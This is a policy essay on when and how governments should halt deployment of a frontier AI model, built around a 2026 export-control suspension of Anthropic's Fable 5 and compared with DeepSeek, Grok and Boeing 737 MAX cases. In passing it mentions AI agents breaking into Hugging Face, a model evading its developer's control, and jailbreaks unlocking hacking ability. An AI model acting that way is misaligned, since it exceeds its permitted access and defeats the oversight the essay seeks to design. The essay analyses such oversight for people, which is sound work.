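| DeepSeek, South Korea | Data sent abroad without consent | Inquiry first, then a voluntary suspension | Delete transferred text, Korean privacy policy, legal basis for transfers | Regulator, in part; deletion unchecked at return | 72 days, new downloads only |
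| Grok, Malaysia | Sexualised images of real people | Formal notices before the block | Safeguards against such images | Regulator; no published tests | 12 days |
| Grok, Indonesia | The same | Immediate block | Steps against misuse | Ministry, after a letter from X | 22 days |
| Boeing 737 MAX, US | Two fatal crashes | None; immediate order | New software, wiring changes, pilot training | FAA, with its own test flights | 616 days |

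The chatbots returned quickly partly because much of the repair was paperwork or website changes. OpenAI could write a privacy notice in days, whereas Boeing had to redesign software that controls an aircraft. The companies also wanted to return, and the Garante took no more than two weeks after its order to tell OpenAI what it had to do.

They also returned quickly because regulators accepted much of the repair without verifying it. That is tolerable for a privacy notice, which anyone can read, but much riskier for a filter, which can appear to work and still fail. The 18-day halt of Fable 5 is a more encouraging precedent because, according to Anthropic, CAISI tested the new filter before the model returned. If so, government testing of a narrow repair need not take months.

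The four AI cases above are weak evidence about catastrophic risk because they mostly concerned privacy and abusive images, where a failed repair harms people but leaves time to try again. For a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the FAA's practice of testing repairs first is the better one to copy, even if it keeps the model offline longer.

### Returning in stages

Restoring access in stages reduces the disruption caused by that caution. In the earlier example, the vetted hospitals and security teams could regain access once a crude filter was working. A small share of the public could follow once the evaluator had tested the precise filter, and everyone else a week later if monitoring found no successful attacks. The order should list the conditions for moving the model to the next stage and for moving it back.

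Restoring access for vetted customers is a poor first stage if the danger comes from the model itself, because a model that evades its developer's control could do so even while working for a vetted customer such as a hospital. In that case, the first stage should be an isolated test environment with no customers.

Different countries may also lift their halts at different times. The EU's aviation regulator did its own review of the Boeing 737 MAX and cleared it to fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA. A developer could face a similar delay with a model. Regulators could help by sharing test results and explaining any extra conditions.

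### Monitoring and repeat violations

South Korea's plan for DeepSeek is a useful minimum: a report within 60 days, at least two follow-up checks, and a local representative whom the regulator can hold to account. An AI regulator would also need to repeat the technical tests, perhaps after one week, one month and three months, because developers often change their models and filters. The FAA went further with the 737 MAX and inspected every newly built aircraft itself before delivery, a job it had previously shared with Boeing.

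Monitoring should have an end date too. Otherwise, a developer that has met every condition remains under special supervision, and officials keep some of the bargaining power that the halt's expiry date was supposed to remove.

If the same flaw comes back, the agency should be able to return the model to the previous stage within hours, because it has already proved the danger. A different flaw should start a new case. Since no safeguards stop every jailbreak, a rule that counted any new one as a repeat violation would let officials reimpose a halt at will, and it would punish developers for looking for flaws. A company that finds a related flaw, reports it and fixes it promptly should be allowed to keep its model online if the remaining risk is under the limit.

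Repeated failures may point to a problem with the company rather than with one product. In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft and approved an inspection procedure 18 days later, which allowed airlines to return each aircraft to service once it passed. But the FAA also barred Boeing from increasing production until the agency was satisfied with the company's quality control. The AI equivalent would be to let the repaired model return to service but delay the developer's next release until an evaluator had checked how the developer tests its models.

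### Paying for a mistaken halt

A developer that did nothing wrong can lose a great deal of money in a halt. One argument for compensating it is that the public should share the cost because the halt protects the public. Another is that officials will check their evidence more carefully if compensation for a mistaken halt comes out of their budget.

The difficulty is deciding which halts count as mistakes. Suppose officials halt a model when there is a 10% chance of disaster, and a halt does more good than harm on average whenever that chance is above 7.2%. The halt is justified, even though in nine out of ten such cases no disaster would have happened without it. An agency that had to pay in all of those cases would soon stop ordering justified halts. A loss in court isn't a good test of a mistake either. The Italian regulator lost its case against OpenAI because it was the wrong authority,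 so the loss doesn't show whether its complaints were correct.

US law currently offers developers little compensation for a halt. A private company that obtains a preliminary injunction normally has to post security, which pays the other side if the injunction turns out to be wrongful, but the federal rules exempt the government. A developer could claim that the government had taken its property without payment. That claim would be difficult to win for a short halt, since the Supreme Court held in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) that even a 32-month freeze on building was not automatically a taking. In the EU, a company can claim damages from the Commission, but it must show a sufficiently serious breach of the law.

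A narrower right to compensation would be fairer. The government could pay for direct losses, up to a cap, if officials withheld or ignored evidence that would have prevented the halt. It could also pay a fixed sum for each day the model stayed offline after an evaluator confirmed that the developer had met every condition. Those days are easy to count, and paying for them would not discourage officials from acting quickly at the start.

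Customers would need separate treatment because they lose money even when a halt is justified. Boeing paid airlines billions of dollars over the grounding of the 737 MAX. A developer whose own violation caused a halt could owe its customers refunds, but if the government ordered the halt by mistake, the government should cover a share of their losses.

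## Fixed rules and case-by-case orders compared

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic could not count on the law to provide a hearing, an expiry date or compensation. Other procedures would have given it some of these protections, but protecting developers in this way can also leave a dangerous model online.

### June 2026 under four procedures

The table assumes that each procedure was already in force (the EU could not enforce its rules on models until August) and that Anthropic had published every required document. It includes all the optional checks in Anthropic's framework. The last column covers a hypothetical AI agency that can halt a model the way the FDA suspends a drug trial.

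| Question | Export order as issued | Anthropic's framework | EU powers | Hold on the FDA pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the facts meet the trigger? | Yes, in Commerce's own judgement | Probably not | Not yet on the ordinary route; doubtful for interim measures | Only if the agency judged the risk unreasonable and significant |
| What evidence would the developer have seen? | A letter without details, and verbal evidence | The evaluator's published review, then the agency's court filing | The exact grounds; the Commission's file only if it faced a fine | A brief explanation at once, full written reasons by 12 July |
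| When could it have responded? | In calls that afternoon, with no formal hearing | In court, before any ordinary remedy | At least 10 working days before the measure, or soon after it if urgent | Before the hold, unless the danger was immediate |
| Which rival models would have been covered? | None | Those of every developer above the size thresholds, under the same standards | Any on the EU market with systemic risk, each in its own case | None automatically, though the same grounds apply to all |
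| When would the halt have ended? | 30 June, after 18 days | No halt | No halt on the ordinary route; no fixed end for interim measures | Between 30 June and 30 July, if the agency met its deadline |

The outcome depends mostly on who may judge the danger. Commerce acted on its own assessment, and an agency modeled on the FDA could do the same, so a published procedure can leave officials almost as much discretion as Commerce Secretary Lutnick had. Anthropic's framework and the EU's ordinary route both depend on a formal evaluation, and as of 12 June no independent evaluator had reported a serious risk.

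By the government's account, officials spent hours in June asking Anthropic to act before issuing the order, much as FDA staff normally talk to a company before imposing a hold under the agency's *IND Application Procedures*. An FDA-style hold could have lasted longer than the actual order. If Anthropic had submitted its new filter on 30 June, the 30-day limit in the FDA's *Manual of Policies and Procedures* (2018) would have given the agency until 30 July to answer, and Fable 5 could have been offline for 48 days.

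The EU's ordinary procedure would have been too slow to halt Fable 5's deployment. With the notice that Article 94 normally requires, it would have taken until about 24 July, and Anthropic had its filter ready by 30 June. Fable 5 would have stayed online with the flaw until the filter was ready, which would have mattered a great deal only if officials, rather than Anthropic, were right about the jailbreak. To use interim measures instead, the Commission would have needed a rule that Anthropic appeared to have broken. A single jailbreak is weak evidence of a breach because no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

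None of the procedures would have settled the argument about rival models. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that the security experts' open letter backed Anthropic's claim that other models could match what the jailbreak produced. The official who told Axios that other models fell short of Mythos added that any model at or above its level would have to go through the government. This is a kind of general standard, but officials did not publish a way to measure that level. Anthropic's framework would hold models of "equivalent capabilities" to the same standards, so officials could have followed it and still singled out Fable 5 by arguing that the model had no equivalent.

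Officials may also have had a condition for ending the halt that Anthropic could not meet. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. A developer cannot repair a federal agency's network the way it can repair a filter. Under the FDA pattern, the company can at least start the review period by sending its response.

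### A danger found between evaluations

Anthropic's framework looks good partly because the jailbreak may have been minor. Suppose Amazon's researchers had instead found a universal jailbreak that gave anyone Mythos 5's full hacking ability. If Anthropic had published its reports, and a qualified evaluator had already done a thorough review and found the risk acceptable, none of the four listed violations would have occurred. With the strictest check in place, the agency could act "only based on the specific violations listed above", so it would have to wait for a new finding.

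The emergency provision in Anthropic's framework would not fill this gap. It allows provisional remedies against imminent catastrophic risks, but it most naturally reads as a faster form of court enforcement, not an additional trigger. If lawmakers adopted both checks, officials could have strong evidence that an attack was coming that night but no legal ground to act on it.

If a danger appeared at a random time, the next risk report would be three months away on average, unless an evaluator chose to report sooner. Most developers would probably withdraw a model with a universal jailbreak long before then. But the power to halt deployment is meant for developers that refuse to do so, and officials say one refused in June.

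Lawmakers could choose not to limit the agency to listed violations. The agency could then act on its own assessment of the risk but would still have to persuade a judge. This would close the gap but restore some of the discretion that Anthropic wanted to exclude. An urgent reassessment would keep more of the limit, but its speed would depend on the evaluator.

### The case for discretion

Discretion lets officials act quickly, but fixed criteria can too. The cutoff came on Friday night, little more than a day after Amazon's warning on Thursday. In a Politico report summarised by IAPP, a senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". If that is accurate, a government facing an immediate danger could not have waited for a new regulation. But officials save time by postponing the hearing and the full explanation, and the FDA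 does this under fixed criteria.

Officials may also know something they cannot publish. For example, explaining the suspicion about Chinese access to Mythos that Albergotti reported might have exposed a source. But if officials had told Anthropic, it could have searched its records for the group and closed any accounts it found. They probably had someone there they could tell, because the Pentagon's security agency had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. It is unclear whether the clearance survived Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

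A stronger reason for discretion is that fixed rules can miss new dangers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the incident matched none of Anthropic's four violations and probably did not meet the states' definition of a critical safety incident, although specialists had only recently drafted both. The export attorney Dilyn Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and exist to govern dual-use capabilities like frontier models. On this view, a broad power written for older technologies lets the government respond before Congress has understood the new one.

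This is a good reason to give officials some power beyond the list, but it doesn't justify leaving that power undefined. Lawmakers could add a general ground for halting deployment when a danger is as serious as the listed ones, and require officials to defend its use before a judge within days.

Unwritten standards are also harder to game, because a developer can't deliberately train a model just below a computing threshold it doesn't know. But companies can still try to influence the officials who apply these standards. Axios did not name the other companies that called officials before the June order, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them sold a competing model.

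Finally, uncertainty may make developers more cautious. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that companies now know about the "tools at our disposal" if they skip voluntary testing, S&P Global reported. But such a threat works only if cooperating lowers a company's risk of being targeted. The think tank CEPA points out that the United States and Britain had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Other developers could reasonably conclude that a review would not protect them.

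### The case for fixed rules

The Cato Institute, writing just after the order, judged it by principles common to most accounts of the rule of law. People should know the rules that apply to them, have a chance to adjust their conduct beforehand, and face only officials with clear authority to act. Officials should also treat like cases alike, so if advanced hacking ability was the reason for the order, other developers should have received letters too.

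The order did badly on all four. Cato overstates the surprise, though, when it says no one saw the controls coming. The White House says it had already threatened Anthropic with export controls over a telecommunications customer, so Anthropic may have had some warning that officials would use this power, but it had no standard to follow.

In a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published on 18 June, a bipartisan group of four House members also asked Lutnick 12 questions, including whether his department had evaluated all models against the same standard, whether it had given the developer the facts and a chance to fix the problem, what criteria it would use to restore access, and who would decide. A published procedure would have answered most of the questions about criteria in advance.

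The predictability of rules also affects what developers build. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders had by then signed the open letter, and that experts feared companies would remove abilities that defenders need. A developer that doesn't know which behaviour will trigger a halt has good reason to block anything that might. The stricter filter on Fable 5 after its return is consistent with this fear, though Anthropic had set its filters broadly before the order.

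Foreign customers also plan for the risk of losing access. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of US export administration, recalls that strict controls on night vision equipment, satellites and encryption encouraged other countries to develop alternatives. He also warns that loose controls let American technology reach China and Russia. Clear rules would not remove that trade-off, but customers could find out which uses might lead to a cutoff.

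The Pentagon's separate dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence that officials can misuse a vague security power. In August, the California court found that the Pentagon had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising the government. Days before labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, Defense Secretary Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. Just after applying the label, the department was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic and wrote that "we are very close here".

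The judge could compare these actions with the official explanation because the department had to submit its records. Courts seldom examine export officials' decisions this way, since Congress has exempted most of them from ordinary court review. The Pentagon case does not prove that the June order was retaliation, and an appeals panel in Washington accepted the Pentagon's security concerns in related litigation. Officials could still enforce fixed rules selectively, but a targeted company could show this by pointing to a rival that had committed the same violation and kept its model online.

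Developers may also be more willing to report flaws if they know what the consequences will be. Nolan reported that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned after the order that AI companies might become less open with the government. Anthropic still disclosed its own models' break-ins after the order, but nobody can count any findings that companies kept to themselves.

A rule that halted a model after every confirmed jailbreak would discourage companies from reporting just as much, so it would have to be more lenient with companies that report promptly, where the risk allows.

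### Objections to both

Some critics object to both case-by-case orders and formal approval. In a later article, the Cato Institute argues that an "FDA for AI" would invite political pressure and regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. But it thinks the current case-by-case practice may be worse. The FDA must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, within the powers Congress gave it. Companies can roughly predict what the FDA will require, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate privately over unpublished standards.

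Cato is right about the process, but the total burden also depends on how often officials intervene. A licensing agency might delay dozens of harmless models a year, while case-by-case orders might seriously harm one or two companies. A small developer that expected officials to ignore it could reasonably prefer case-by-case orders. Cato wants a third option, a law limited to significant risks, with constitutional checks on the regulators.

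The R Street Institute objects to using export controls on hosted AI models. It argues that export controls work because inspectors can follow goods by serial number, visit warehouses and check where a shipment ended up. A hosted model has no shipment to follow, and an American can forward the model's answers to anyone. R Street also warns that any future administration could use the same power against a company it finds inconvenient.

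These are strong objections to sorting users by nationality, but R Street goes too far in suggesting that a hosted model has no point of control. The developer controls access through its servers, and Anthropic used them to cut off every user in the world. A law designed for halting models could rely on this control without the fiction that each answer is an export.

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an American Enterprise Institute article, Lyons (2026) argues against vetting models before release. Testers can estimate a drug's risks because its chemical properties are fixed, but a model can respond to an almost unlimited range of inputs, and it can fail in ways no tester has thought of. In Lyons's view, government approval would therefore give a false sense of security. Lyons would instead rely on companies to police themselves, citing Anthropic's decision to withhold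 the first Mythos model from the public, and on lawsuits to punish those that fail.

The uncertainty Lyons describes is actually a reason to have a halting procedure, because if tests before release can't find every danger, someone has to be able to act on the dangers that appear afterwards. Self-policing also can't settle a disagreement between a company and the government about a risk, like the one that arose a month after the article appeared. Lawsuits can deter ordinary harms, but they work poorly for a catastrophe that would cost more than any company could pay.

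Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, has raised the prospect of endless disputes over each release. This would be a serious problem if every model needed approval. It would be a smaller problem if officials could act only after a specific finding, because most releases would never lead to a case. Companies could still dispute every finding, so the deadlines for evaluators and judges matter.

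A related view is that any gate for releasing models becomes political, whoever designs it. Cato points out that the FDA could order extra reviews of a drug for political reasons, and that retaliation is a particular danger with a product people use to express opinions. Politics probably influences every regulator to some degree. But the June order came without any formal gate, so refusing to build one does not prevent political influence. Independent evaluators and judges would at least leave officials with fewer decisions to make alone.

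In *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee*, Representative Sam Liccardo (2026) proposes rewarding safe developers. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would identify the industry's best practices for each kind of risk and name the models that meet them. The developers of those models would gain a safe harbour from liability under state law for that risk. CAISI would raise the standard as developers improved.

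Liccardo's plan avoids having to define safety in a statute, and it gives companies a commercial reason to compete on safeguards. But it would not have resolved the June dispute. Anthropic says testing showed that Fable 5's safeguards were substantially better than those of any earlier model, so Fable 5 might have qualified for the safe harbour in the same week that officials wanted it offline. Because best practice is a relative standard, the least dangerous models would qualify even if every leading model were dangerous, and their developers would gain protection from some of the lawsuits that Lyons relies on. The plan could therefore work alongside a power to halt deployment, but could not replace it.

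The last objection concerns Anthropic's motives. David Sacks, the White House adviser, has accused the company of using fear of AI to get regulations that suit it. When Anthropic's chief executive called in June for the government to have the power to block or reverse releases, Axios expected new accusations that strict rules would lock in the company's dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*).

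The proposed thresholds partly answer this criticism, because they exempt small companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* adds that fines would depend on global revenue, so the largest developers would risk the largest fines. But compliance would still take a larger share of revenue from a company just above the threshold than from a much larger one. Suppose evaluations and paperwork cost $20 million a year. That would be 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.04% for one earning $50 billion. Public funding for evaluators, which Anthropic also suggests, would reduce the difference.

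The charge is stronger against the checks on the agency, which would probably have kept Fable 5 online. Anthropic did not write those checks in response to the order, because it published the framework first, but every large developer would benefit from them. Lawmakers can accept the case for a statute and still write a broader trigger than Anthropic wants.

### An emergency power inside a general rule

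A hybrid would use fixed rules for most cases and keep a limited, temporary power to act on dangers the rules miss. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* comes closest to this. Under its proposal, officials would publish which capabilities lead to a review, how severe a flaw must be to count as an emergency, how much notice the developer gets and how it can appeal. CAISI would test the models, and the export bureau could restrict one only on CAISI's written finding. To issue an emergency order, the government would need a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm", which Congress would receive within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

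Some of these details need changing. Officials who had to wait for broad, ongoing harm would act too late to prevent a catastrophe. The June halt lasted 18 days, so a 30-day limit would not have shortened it. New evidence is also a poor test for renewal, because an unrepaired flaw can be just as dangerous on day 31 even if nobody has learned more about it.

A tighter version would keep the listed violations and require the agency to go to court over them. For a danger outside the list, the agency could order a halt of up to four days if it met three conditions:

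- Its testers had reproduced the finding, or a reviewer with a security clearance had examined the intelligence behind it.
- The risk would exceed a published limit before the ordinary procedure could finish.
- No milder measure would work in time.

The halt would end after four days unless the agency had filed its case in court. A judge could then extend it to 30 days in total while an independent evaluator reassessed the model. After that, the halt could continue only if the evaluator had found a significant risk, which is one of the listed violations. The emergency order would therefore cover the gap between evaluations, and then the general rule would apply.

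The agency would also have to run the same test on the closest rival models and give the judge the results. It would not have to halt those models at once, but would have to explain any difference in treatment. Congress would need to stop officials from using export letters to avoid the procedure, which Beier and MacCarthy expect them to do otherwise.

If the jailbreak had been universal, officials could have taken Fable 5 offline on 12 June, and the evaluator would have had until 12 July to confirm the danger. A judge reviewing a halt over the jailbreak that Amazon actually reported would soon have learned whether small, cheap models could write the same exploit code. If they could, the halt would probably have ended within days.

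The hybrid would still fail in some cases. It could not stop people from using copies of a model whose weights are public, and a halt of Fable 5 would leave Kimi available. A danger that builds slowly might never be urgent enough to justify using the emergency power. When an order expired, officials could issue a second one on slightly different grounds. Lawmakers could forbid a second order for the same flaw, but then lawyers would argue about whether two jailbreaks involved the same flaw.

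Judges may also hesitate to overrule officials when the evidence is secret. Even the California court that ruled against the Pentagon accepted that courts owe the government deference on important national security questions. If officials' real concern is that federal networks need several more weeks of repairs, fixing the filter would not satisfy them. A judge would then have to decide whether the public should lose access to a model because the government is not ready for it, and the three conditions do not clearly settle that question.

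The design also depends on an agency that can run the tests quickly and fairly. The Atlantic Council says CAISI lacks sufficient funding and a confirmed director. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, so a secretary who wanted a halt would oversee the people checking whether it was justified.
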